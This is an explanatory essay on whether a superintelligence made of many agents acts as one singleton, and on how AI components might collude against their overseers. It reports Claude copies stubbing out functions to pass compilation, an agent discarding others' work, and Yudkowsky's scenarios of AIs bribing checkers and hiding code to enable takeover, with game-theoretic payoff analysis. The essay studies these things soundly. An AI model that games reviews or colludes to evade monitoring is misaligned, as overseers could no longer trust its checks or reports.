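# Distributed and Hierarchical Superintelligence: When Many Parts Count as a Singleton, and Why Collusion Between Them Matters

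## What a singleton is and the three questions it raises

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency stands at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for thinking about the long-run future of humanity. One of his candidates is a superintelligence, meaning a system of one or many parts that far exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest. In 2026, companies run AI systems as hundreds or thousands of agents (programs in which a trained model takes actions on its own), which divide up a job and send one another messages. A superintelligence that grew out of systems like these would have parts, rather than being one machine with one mind. The parts might check one another, but they might also act together, in which case dividing the system into parts would not protect anyone.

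Suppose an AI system has a core model that directs several thousand components, meaning parts of the system that run separately. The core breaks a goal into tasks and assigns them to components. Some components do the work, others inspect it and can send it back, and a person reads the final result. Is that person dealing with one agent or with thousands? How much should the person trust an inspector's approval if the inspector and the worker run the same model?

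A smaller version of this took place in May 2026. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he moved Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and he estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it. Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic (which owns Bun and employs Sumner), did it in eleven days under his supervision. To clear about 16,000 compiler errors, 64 copies of Claude worked at once in sixteen groups of four. In each group, one copy fixed the code, two reviewed the fix and one applied the corrections. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* mentions "hundreds of agents" for the same project. The reviewers saw only the changed lines, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote them, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught real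 faults, including code that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice.

The division of labour addresses a known weakness. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a "self-preferential bias", Claude's tendency to favour its own findings when judging them, and recommends giving the judging to a separate agent with its own context. But in Sumner's project the separate agent was also Claude. At one stage he wanted the code to compile, and copies of Claude took this as permission to replace the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. They also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject such code, and the workarounds stopped within hours. The reviewers had presumably been letting at least some of them through until a human stepped in.

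Humans can't step in everywhere, though. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, about 50 of which reached a person. As far as Anthropic's figures show, no single core directs all those agents, so this is not quite the case above, but it does show how much people already rely on machines to check other machines.

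### Bostrom's definition

In a 2006 note in the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations*, Bostrom writes that the agency at the top of a singleton could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lay within its reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

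Bostrom's examples of singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Other examples have no central authority. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as a single agency "in the broad sense". Another example is a moral code whose followers favor one another. Once enough agents follow it and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code may become universal without anyone imposing it.

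Bostrom requires the moral code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society. Pablo describes the general requirement similarly in an Effective Altruism Forum entry, writing that humanity would be a singleton if it behaved "roughly like a coherent agent". The word "roughly" leaves open how coherent the behaviour must be, and much of the later disagreement about AI systems with many parts is about this question.

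Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents, each pursuing its own goals, as a liberal democracy does now. Even a superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might be almost invisible, enforcing a few background conditions such as security, and might deliberately increase the diversity inside itself if that helped it reach its goals. We therefore can't infer that a singleton's parts want the same things or would cover for one another.

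On his account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and this is the main argument in their favour. A singleton could stop an arms race. It could prevent a scramble for space that would waste resources everyone might have used, which the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts will happen without a singleton. It could also guard against extreme inequality, or against evolutionary pressures that lead to dreadful outcomes.

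The danger is that the singleton turns out bad. Today, a state that ruins its economy may lose ground to its competitors, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may intervene, and better-run societies nearby offer a model for reform. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections because nothing exists outside it, and Bostrom thinks it might last forever with good enough surveillance and security technology. He still thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form some kind of singleton. One remedy he mentions is for a good singleton to keep an internal ecology of different societies. That would replace some of the lost outside checks with internal ones, provided the internal ones stay independent.

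### Spread out, one agent, in charge

Discussions of distributed superintelligence tend to conflate three questions: whether the system is physically spread out, whether it is one agent, and whether it rules, in the sense of having Bostrom's two powers. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

A chess program that runs on a hundred processors in different cities is spread out, but it rules nothing. If any software is one agent, this program is, because every processor helps choose a single move in pursuit of a single goal. Stock exchanges house the trading programs of rival banks side by side in one building. Those programs are not spread out, and they are plainly not one agent, since each makes its money partly at the expense of the others. A superintelligent machine could also sit in one building, and if nobody anywhere could resist it, it would be one agent that rules without being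 spread out.

Rule without agency is harder to picture, but a variant of Bostrom's moral code comes close. In this variant, everyone on Earth enforces a rule against violent attack and agrees on nothing else. Nobody can escape or overthrow the rule. But it doesn't steer the world towards any goal, and nobody makes decisions for everyone. The code is not prescriptive enough to meet Bostrom's condition for a singleton, though that might not matter to someone who wanted to break the rule.

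Keeping the questions apart matters because a system can consist of many machines in many places and still be a single party with the power, as the chess program's hundred processors show. A singleton's parts can also disagree. The world republic is a singleton, but its billions of citizens agree on very little.

### Three architectures

A superintelligence with many parts could take at least three forms, and an argument sound for one often fails for another.

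In a *replicated system*, many copies stay in agreement and together behave as one machine. A copy is a component that runs the same trained model as another, whatever its instructions or memory. Banks and web companies have long kept important records this way. Several computers hold the same data and apply the same changes in the same order, so that if one breaks down, the rest carry on. An AI version would feed the same inputs to every copy and act on the output they settle on. If the copies disagree, something has gone wrong. Sumner's 64 Claudes were copies but not a replicated system, because each had its own task and received different inputs.

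A *hierarchical system* has a core that sets goals and gives tasks to deployed components, which report back to it. Much of today's practice looks like this. Anthropic describes its Research system as a lead agent that coordinates the process and delegates to specialized subagents working in parallel. The software company Cursor, in an experiment covered by Fortune (2026), organized hundreds of agents into "planners", "workers" and "judges". Lin reports in Cursor's own account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that the agents wrote over a million lines of code. The core decides who checks whom and what the checkers see. Whether the core and components make up one agent or a network depends on which test of being one agent is used, and philosophers and engineers have offered several.

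A *diverse network* has no common core, and its components differ in their models, training, information or objectives. An example would be the purchasing agents of a hundred companies, built by different developers and negotiating with one another. Few such systems work well yet. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined requests and responses, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

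Real systems mix these forms. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents, all running on one unreleased model, found it under the direction of the company's mathematicians. OpenAI had suggested versions of the problem that would end in a proof to some groups of agents and versions that would end in a disproof to others, so agents running on the same model had opposing assignments. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents sent 2.7 million messages on this problem in about 88 hours. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then put the result into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. That check does not depend on any agent's honesty, although someone still has to make sure that the statement in Lean is the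 one mathematicians care about. Most of what people want from AI systems has no equivalent of Lean, so other agents or people have to do the checking.

### Coordination, collusion and defection

The *principal* is the person or body a system should be working for. In the Bun project it was Sumner. *Coordination* means that components adjust their actions to one another, whether the effect is good or bad, and any system with more than one component needs some. Sumner's system did not have enough at first. About two minutes into the main run, one Claude shelved all the uncommitted changes in the shared folder and another brought them back. Soon a command discarded uncommitted work, so Sumner had to forbid such commands.

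*Collusion* is coordination between components against the interests of the principal, or of others they should serve. A reviewing copy would be colluding if it knowingly approved broken code in the expectation that its own work would get the same favour. The empty stand-ins in the Bun project probably were not collusion. Many copies of one model can misread an instruction in the same way without adjusting to one another. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail at once from one shared source. The two can look identical to the principal, since in both cases the reviewer approves bad work, but they need different remedies. Adding a reviewer that doesn't share the blind spot helps against a common-cause failure, but to help against collusion, that reviewer also needs a reason not to join in. Anthropic reports instances of collusion among Claude agents in the experiments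 behind *Patterns and problems*.

A component *defects* when it refuses to join a collusive arrangement or exposes one. The term comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which police hold two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year; if both testify, each serves five; if only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does (no prison instead of one year, or five years instead of ten). So both testify and serve five years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

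This is bad for the suspects, but the police set it up on purpose, and a principal who wants honest checks is in the same position as the police. The principal benefits from setting things up so that a component does better by exposing a bad arrangement than by keeping quiet. Two features of AI systems could undermine this. Components may deal with one another repeatedly, so that the threat of later retaliation keeps everyone silent. Copies of one model may also be so alike that each can expect the others to choose as it does, which makes joint silence look safe. The central dispute about collusion is whether designers can overcome such obstacles, or whether sufficiently capable systems would find a way to act together regardless.

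Checks between components protect the principal only if the components don't act together against it. If they do, many components checking each other give no more assurance than one, and people can only trust or distrust the system as a whole.

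## The view that advanced systems would act as one

Some people believe that AI systems will stop being effective checks on one another once they are capable enough, because they will find a way to act together against the people they are supposed to serve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone.

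In point 34, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences living alongside humanity, each with a different utility function (a rule that scores every possible outcome by how much the system prefers it). He thinks the natural result is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". Humans can't take part, he argues, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. In point 35, he argues that people can't keep playing different AIs off against each other once the AIs can coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, or about what that code is likely to be. "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent", he writes, even if people think they have set its members against each other.

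If he is right, nobody has to design a diverse network as a single agent, because its members would make it one.

Yudkowsky has also made an argument that does not involve code. If twenty entities much smarter than us can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, we would be rash to count on betrayal. They will look for the better outcome and may reach it in a way we did not think of. This argument is a reason for caution more than a proof. His example of how two AIs might cooperate gives critics more to examine.

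### The designer and the checker

Suppose people ask one AI to design nanosystems, which are molecular-scale machines, and ask another to check the designs for danger. Unknown to anyone, the designer's only goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's only goal is to fill it with paperclips. The pairing looks safe because the checker, which gains nothing from a universe full of staples, should report any design that would lead to one.

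But the designer can commit itself to giving half the universe to whichever agent checks its designs, as long as the designs pass. It doesn't need to know that the checker wants paperclips, since half a universe is useful for almost any goal. If the checker reports the design, people throw it away and the checker gets few paperclips or none. So the checker approves the design in exchange for half the universe, provided it can verify that the designer will keep the commitment.

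The argument depends on that verification, which also excludes people. A human could not tell a real commitment from a fake one, so the designer would gain nothing by making a commitment to a human.

Yudkowsky adds a version for readers who distrust this kind of commitment. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design. A superhuman checker can see from the code that the new machine will divide the universe between designer and checker, but the human overseers can't. The checker only has to read the design, which people have already asked it to do, so it doesn't have to trust the designer or understand how the designer thinks.

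### Programs that read each other

In the version with a commitment, each AI cooperates on the condition that the other does. Game theorists have studied such conditional cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The players cooperate with each other, so if they are a designer and its checker, their principal would call it collusion. In the ordinary game both players defect, as the two suspects did.

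The answer changes if each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before choosing. This is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, as Tennenholtz (2004) points out in *Program Equilibrium*. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. The game is played only once, so the cooperation doesn't depend on fear of later retaliation.

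He extends the result to games with any number of players, so it applies to twenty superintelligences as well as to two. Each player has a "threat point", the payoff the others could hold it to if they all worked against it. Any outcome that the players' strategies can produce, and that gives everyone at least their threat point, is the result of some program equilibrium. The programs play their parts in the chosen outcome as long as all the texts match, and if one player deviates, the others punish it. Many outcomes meet these conditions, including the one in which both prisoners defect, so the theorem shows that joint action can be stable but not that the players will arrive at it.

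Trust based on matching source code is also fragile. Critch points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one contains an irrelevant comment that the other lacks, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. The method would suit exact copies, but Yudkowsky's designer and checker are different systems.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removes this restriction with a program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof, using the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though one might expect both searches to fail, since each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Critch reports that he and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked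 all got this wrong at first.

The two programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. The argument takes four steps.

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If P had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the formal system can prove it.
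3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The argument also works for two versions of FairBot with different code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". A proof of A would make B true, and a proof of B would make A true. So a proof of "A and B" would make "A and B" true, and by Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable. These arguments assume that the formal system proves only true statements, an assumption that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states in its own derivation. On that assumption, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

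A real computer can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Critch shows that the result still holds when the length of the proofs is limited, as long as the limit is high enough. Subject to some technical conditions, it holds for any two programs that each cooperate if they find a proof that the other will.

Barasz and colleagues disliked that FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could have taken the 3 points by defecting. They therefore built PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against any program that cooperates unconditionally. This may be the closest the formal work comes to Yudkowsky's claim that humanity would be left out. People who can't tell whether an AI will cooperate can't make their own cooperation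 conditional on its cooperation, so a system like PrudentBot would have no reason to treat them well.

It is unclear how much these theorems show about real superintelligences. Barasz and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky, ask whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as artificial, and the computations might be intractably long. They also leave open what happens when there are several ways to cooperate and the players prefer different ones, or when three players must agree on how to split a prize. Dividing a universe among twenty superintelligences would involve both difficulties.

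Later work has not made the theory much more predictive. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found designs that cooperate when expected to defect, and others that do the reverse. They conclude that even the outcomes of single games between such programs are still poorly understood. This undermines confidence that AIs would cooperate, and equally a designer's confidence that they wouldn't. The setting is no longer purely theoretical, since language-model agents in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) wrote programs that read their opponents' code and adapted to it.

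### Merging into a successor

AIs might not need to keep checking one another's commitments. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compares them to two companies that want to work together. The companies can trade, which means bargaining, enforcing contracts and losing some deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these difficulties but leaves the owners with the permanent problem of getting managers and staff to serve the owners' interests.

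Two AIs could merge without that permanent problem by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of their utility functions. They could build it at a site they both monitor, gradually transfer all their information and property to it, and then shut down. Each would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI has the agreed goal. Dai thinks this is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. The second version of Yudkowsky's example is stronger for the same reason, since the checker there also inspects a new machine rather than its partner's mind.

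Dai suggests that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily in this way until only one was left, which would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. He also describes a process for minds that can't merge but can modify themselves, in which every member of a group adopts the same combined goal and a trusted third party verifies the change. He notes that this process may stop one step short of a singleton, because the last two groups would have no third party to trust.

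A weighted average of two AIs' goals can be hard to agree on. Suppose a kilogram of steel makes 1,000 paperclips or 30,000 staples. A successor that gave equal weight to each paperclip and each staple would make only staples, and the paperclip AI would get no paperclips. Even if verification is easy for AIs, the parents would still have to bargain over the weights or write an even split into the successor's goal.

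In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai draws two consequences. One concerns Robin Hanson's hope that people could live well among far more capable robots. Hanson compares them to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to offer but can live well if the locals respect property rights. The locals will do so if they rely on the same laws among themselves. Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace, so there would be no shared law to protect people.

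The other consequence is that a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people shut it down or change how it works, seemingly can't merge with an AI that people can't alter. Dai considers this a disadvantage, because AIs that merge would outcompete AIs that don't. Corrigibility, where designers can achieve it, therefore also hinders this particular route to collusion.

### When silence pays both

Whether two AIs with different goals would cover for each other depends on what each can expect from staying silent and from exposing the other. Suppose the paperclip AI and the staples AI each know that the other is planning a takeover, and each can either stay silent or expose the other to the people in charge. For either AI, the whole universe is worth 100 and half of it is worth 50. If both stay silent, they succeed with probability *p* and split the universe, and otherwise get nothing. If only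 one exposes the other, people shut down the silent one and reward the exposer with resources worth 10. If each exposes the other, people keep both running on a tight budget worth 5.

| | Staples AI stays silent | Staples AI exposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip AI stays silent** | 50*p* each | Paperclip AI 0, staples AI 10 |
| **Paperclip AI exposes** | Paperclip AI 10, staples AI 0 | 5 each |

If the takeover has an even chance of success, an AI that expects its partner to stay silent gets 25 by also staying silent and only 10 by exposing its partner. The two can therefore cooperate without a commitment if each is confident that the other will stay silent. Without that confidence, they may still expose each other, because an AI that expects to be exposed gets 5 by exposing its partner and 0 by staying silent.

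If the chance of success is 15 percent, mutual silence is worth 7.5. Exposure is now the better choice for each AI whatever its partner does, though both would still prefer mutual silence to mutual exposure. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so to collude the AIs would need the conditional commitments that Tennenholtz and Barasz study. At 5 percent, mutual silence is worth only 2.5, so even perfect commitments would give them no reason to collude. With these payoffs, commitments change the outcome only when the chance of success is between 10 and 20 percent. A larger reward for exposure would widen that range. At a reward of 60, silence without a commitment would never be the better choice, however likely success was.

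Different goals do not make this game zero-sum, although people often assume they do. In a zero-sum game, every gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. Each player would score its own victory as 1, the other's as −1 and the destruction of both as 0. It would then be indifferent between destruction and a coin toss for the universe, since half of 1 plus half of −1 is 0. The paperclip AI, however, scores both a universe of staples and being shut down as 0, so it would much rather take the coin toss than be destroyed.

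Yudkowsky accepts that if two AIs had exactly opposite utility functions, at least one of them might have a reason to betray the other. A system that wanted as few paperclips as possible would gladly expose a paperclip maximizer. Some critics think this is easy to arrange, since a designer can have one AI minimize whatever the other maximizes. But *AGI Ruin* argues that training a system on an exact objective does not give it that objective as its own goal. If so, two systems trained on opposite objectives might end up with goals that differ without being opposite, which would leave room for a deal.

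### Whether the coalition would hold

Critics have also argued that competition between AIs becomes zero-sum in the long run. AIs with ambitious goals would all seek control over resources, and on this view one of them will eventually control everything. Any alliance between them would last only until one was strong enough to overpower the rest, as Germany and Japan might have turned on each other had they won the Second World War. Humanity would be one more player, and an AI could as easily side with people against another AI as join that AI against people.

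The usual reply to the claim that AIs would fight each other is that they have reasons to compromise, because war wastes resources, everyone might die, and an AI may value half the universe at much more than half the value of the whole. AIs also have a common interest when people set them to check each other, because people can still switch both of them off at that point. This is true whatever the AIs might do to each other later.

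The payoffs above can be used to test the critics' point. Suppose both AIs are certain that their alliance will end in a fight and that the winner will take everything, ignoring any damage from the fight. If the takeover has an even chance of success, silence is worth 50 multiplied by an AI's chance of winning the later fight, while exposing a silent partner is worth 10. An AI therefore prefers silence if it thinks its chance of winning is more than one in five. Two evenly matched AIs would stay silent even though each expected the alliance to end in betrayal. An AI that gave itself a one in twenty chance would expect only 2.5 from silence, so it would do better to report its partner to the people in charge. The prospect of a later break-up therefore protects people when the AIs are unequal and the weaker one knows it, unless the stronger one can commit itself to sharing.

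Hanson draws a similar difficulty from human history. A coalition that destroys outsiders and takes their property has to worry that its members may turn on each other next, as the leaders of the French Revolution did. If people agreed to kill everyone over 80 and divide their wealth, nobody could credibly promise to stop there, and most people would be safer leaving property rights alone. AIs might respect human property for the same reason.

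The reply is that AIs, unlike the revolutionaries, could rewrite themselves before the takeover so that none would ever want to turn on another, or merge so that nobody is left to betray. Either would solve the problem that a stronger AI cannot credibly promise to share. But both require each AI to be able to verify what another is or has become.

### Systems that nobody can read

That is a serious problem for AIs that resemble present ones. A neural network's code only describes how to multiply and add billions of numbers. The system's behavior depends on those numbers, and nobody can identify a commitment by reading them, so FairBot could not prove that the system would cooperate. An AI might also display code other than the code it runs. A system that can prove its good faith may also be able to fake the proof, and one that always showed its true code to strangers would be open to exploitation.

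Yudkowsky, though, writes of AIs reasoning about probabilities over each other's code, which does not require proofs. A fairly good prediction may be enough. Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma does whatever it predicts the other will do, and is right with probability *a*. With Critch's payoffs, the other player's expected payoff is 2*a* if it cooperates and 3 − 2*a* if it defects, so cooperating is better when *a* is above 75 percent. AIs could learn to make such predictions by observation, as they learn about the rest of the world. The other player must still know that its opponent acts on predictions, so some of the problem of trust remains.

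AIs can also predict each other by simulation, which requires the ability to run a network but no understanding of the numbers inside it. However, if two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. *GroundedFairBot*, a program cited in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability and otherwise running its opponent and copying the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that choice. If the probability is 1 percent, the chain is about a hundred simulations long on average. Simulation works only if an AI can obtain a faithful copy of its partner, which designers may be able to prevent.

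Neither answer would let people join the coalition. Yudkowsky argues that if people could predict a superintelligence this well, they would not need several AIs, because they could bargain directly with one. In the worst case, neural networks stay opaque to people but become readable to advanced AIs, which could then form binding agreements that people can neither join nor detect. If the networks stay opaque to everyone, agreements between AIs would involve the same sort of guesswork as agreements between people.

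A more hopeful possibility is that some of the twenty superintelligences care about people at least a little. Their skill at reading each other would then help them find one another, and they might form a coalition that protects humanity against the others. Even if they fail to share our values in different ways, they could still agree on keeping people alive. But the coalition would act on its own members' goals, and people would have no way to hold it to those goals. It also wouldn't restore the original plan, in which people stay in charge and use the AIs to check one another.

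The ability to coordinate will probably also grow gradually. Present AIs can't merge their goals or prove commitments to each other, and there may be a long period in which AIs are very useful but still poor at colluding. Yudkowsky accepts that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but he thinks they would be too weak to matter. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop someone else from building a dangerous one soon afterwards. The engineer Eric Drexler disagrees. He thinks systems with limited tasks could help people build strong defences in time, and that designers can make collusion fail even among systems with superhuman abilities.

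## The view that collusion can be prevented by design

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that highly capable AI need not consist of minds with goals of their own, like Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences. He treats intelligence as a capacity for doing tasks, which engineers can divide up and organise. One of his examples is Google's translation system. It has no goal beyond translating a given sentence, and it would not acquire one merely by becoming better at translation than any human, even if it drew on the wide knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives that good translation needs.

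Drexler thinks many such systems together could do whatever people want from a superintelligence, including building further systems. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) compares this to physical technology. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines.

If every component were like the translator, collusion would hardly arise, because no component would have a goal that colluding could advance. But Drexler allows that components may have goals nobody intended and may give deceptive answers to pursue them. He claims that people can still arrange untrustworthy components so that the answers of the whole are trustworthy, much as a company can get reliable accounts from a bookkeeper and an auditor without being sure that either is honest. According to Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting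 AI* (2025), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish this idea around 1990.

### Agencies instead of agents

Suppose a city needs new software to control its power grid. It could give the whole job to one very capable agent, which would form a plan internally and carry it out. Drexler would have the city set up what he calls an agency, and he divides the work roughly like this:

1. Generative models compete to propose designs and to criticise them.
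2. People choose a design, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems.
3. Specialised agents build the software in stages, competing to deliver on time and within budget.
4. Other AI systems monitor the work and report to people, who can change the plan.

The models receive the goal as a prompt, and people discard most of the models' output. Drexler points out that in an agency, the system that makes a plan has to pass it to other components that act on it. Those components can therefore inspect the plan, whereas a single agent could keep its plan to itself. A badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

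Nate Soares of MIRI objects that if AI is divided into services, either the division leaves out the core of intelligence and the services are too weak to matter, or one service has enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of making an AI safe. Drexler replies that his argument about collusion never assumed limited intelligence. He says an agency divides up roles, and a model of any capability could fill any or all of them.

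This answers Soares's first alternative better than his second. If one model fills every role, the agency's designers and critics are copies of each other. People still make the choice, but if the designer and all the critics are hiding the same thing, people will choose without knowing about it, so the agency's value depends on how well it resists collusion.

### Conditions that help or hinder collusion

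Suppose the system that designs the grid software hides a back door that would let it take control later. Any competent critic can detect the back door but might not report it. Drexler lists conditions that would make such collusion easier and pairs each with an opposite that would make it harder. He gave five pairs in 2019 and added one on communication in 2022. He also argues that engineers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions that hinder collusion.

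Adding critics can make collusion harder, because a designer that needs only one accomplice when it has one critic may need fifty when it has fifty. Engineers who want good answers would use many systems anyway, since competing proposals give them more to choose from and different critics catch different faults.

Adding critics, however, helps only if the conspiracy can't survive defectors. If the software goes ahead when a majority of the fifty critics approve it, the conspiracy can succeed even if twenty-four of them object. If any one critic can stop the software by pointing out the back door, all fifty must stay silent. This difference also explains an apparent counterexample from politics. Authoritarian rulers purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a coup doesn't need everyone in the circle, and a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters. Drexler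 replies that even among humans, defectors make large conspiracies more difficult, which is true where one informer can ruin the plot.

Giving every critic a veto can block many sound designs. If each of fifty critics independently raised a false alarm on 2 percent of sound designs, about 64 percent of sound designs would meet at least one objection. An objection therefore has to be something others can check, such as an input that opens the back door.

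Similar actors can collude more easily because they may share objectives and can predict one another. The city would do better with a critic from another developer, trained on different data and scored on the security holes it finds. Engineers have reason to give critics and designers opposing goals even when collusion isn't a concern, since a critic whose goal is to get the design approved is of little use.

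If communication were free, the designer could offer the critics something in return for their silence, and the critics could coordinate their reports. Drexler would let information flow only through a few chosen channels, which also reduces unwanted dependencies between components. Sumner's reviewers worked under a limit of this kind. But people can't close off the design itself as a channel, and in Yudkowsky's version the designer hides its offer there. The other conditions would have to prevent that, since restrictions on messages wouldn't.

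Repeated interaction makes collusion easier because agents can reward and punish each other. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives an example in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). Every day, each of two agents can try to steal a cookie. A successful thief gains 1 point. If the other agent interferes, it gains 1 point and the thief loses 2. If the game lasted only one day, each agent would do better by interfering, so no theft would succeed. Over many days, though, two agents that leave each other alone each gain 1 point a day. An agent that breaks this arrangement gains 2 points that day, 1 from stealing and 1 from interfering, but gains nothing once the other agent starts interfering too. If the game goes on long enough, both do better by letting each other steal.

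Drexler would prevent this by applying a fixed model afresh to each problem. The critic of the grid software would then not remember earlier designs or see what became of them, so it couldn't return a favour. Engineers also like fixed models because their results are stable. Christiano warns, though, that agents who meet only once may still collude if they can make commitments or predict each other's reasoning, as in the conditional cooperation between programs that read each other.

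The remaining condition is common knowledge, since a critic that is willing to collude still needs to know that the others are willing too. Suppose people ask it to check one file for security faults, and it finds a back door. It may not know how many other critics are reading the same file, whether one of them has already reported the back door, or whether people planted it as a test, so it risks being caught if it stays silent. Drexler thinks designers would naturally give each system the information its task requires and often leave out the rest.

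### Whether good engineering points the same way

Drexler's list draws on elementary game theory, not on experiments with AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, still wants to fund studies of how similarity, communication, numbers and objectives affect collusion. The list is a reasonable set of hypotheses, but the claim that good engineering favours the conditions that make collusion harder needs more scrutiny than the hypotheses do.

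Developers have strong reasons to make agents communicate. Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination will prevail over uncoordinated brute-force search in finding software vulnerabilities. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026) notes that developers train agents to coordinate on coding jobs too large for one agent. It argues that it would be hard to train agents to coordinate only when people want them to, because the situations where people want coordination resemble those where they don't. On this evidence, efficient engineering favours specialised roles, as Drexler expected, but it also favours free communication.

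That is less damaging to his position than it looks, because the conditions don't have to hold everywhere. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes result all ran on one model and exchanged millions of messages, but the final check in Lean did not depend on their honesty. Designers of the grid software could likewise talk freely among themselves, as long as the critics stayed out of the conversation. The separation has to be strict between the components that propose and those that check. This makes checking somewhat less efficient, since a critic that can question the designer will understand the design sooner.

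Alexander doubts that people would accept such disadvantages for long. He expects pressure to build agents that act on their own, because they will be more effective than systems that hand plans to people for approval. Drexler disagrees, though he accepts that a single agent may suit fast, narrow tasks such as driving a car. A factory or a new drug takes many skills over a long time, and he thinks the drawbacks of putting the planning, the work and the auditing into one opaque process would outweigh the savings. Companies do separate these roles, but they do so partly because of laws and past fraud, and a developer in a hurry might not separate them.

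### The chance that nobody breaks ranks

Adding components makes a conspiracy more likely to be exposed if they decide independently, but not if they always decide alike. Suppose, for illustration, that each component has a 5 percent chance of defecting and that a single defector is enough to expose the conspiracy. If the components decide independently, the chance that none of *n* components defects is 0.95 to the power *n*. If they are copies that always decide alike, that chance stays at 0.95, however many there are.

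| Number of components | All independent | Copies of five independent models | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The protection that critics give the city depends on how many independent decisions they make. If copies of one model always decide alike, a hundred critics running on five models give no more protection than five critics would.

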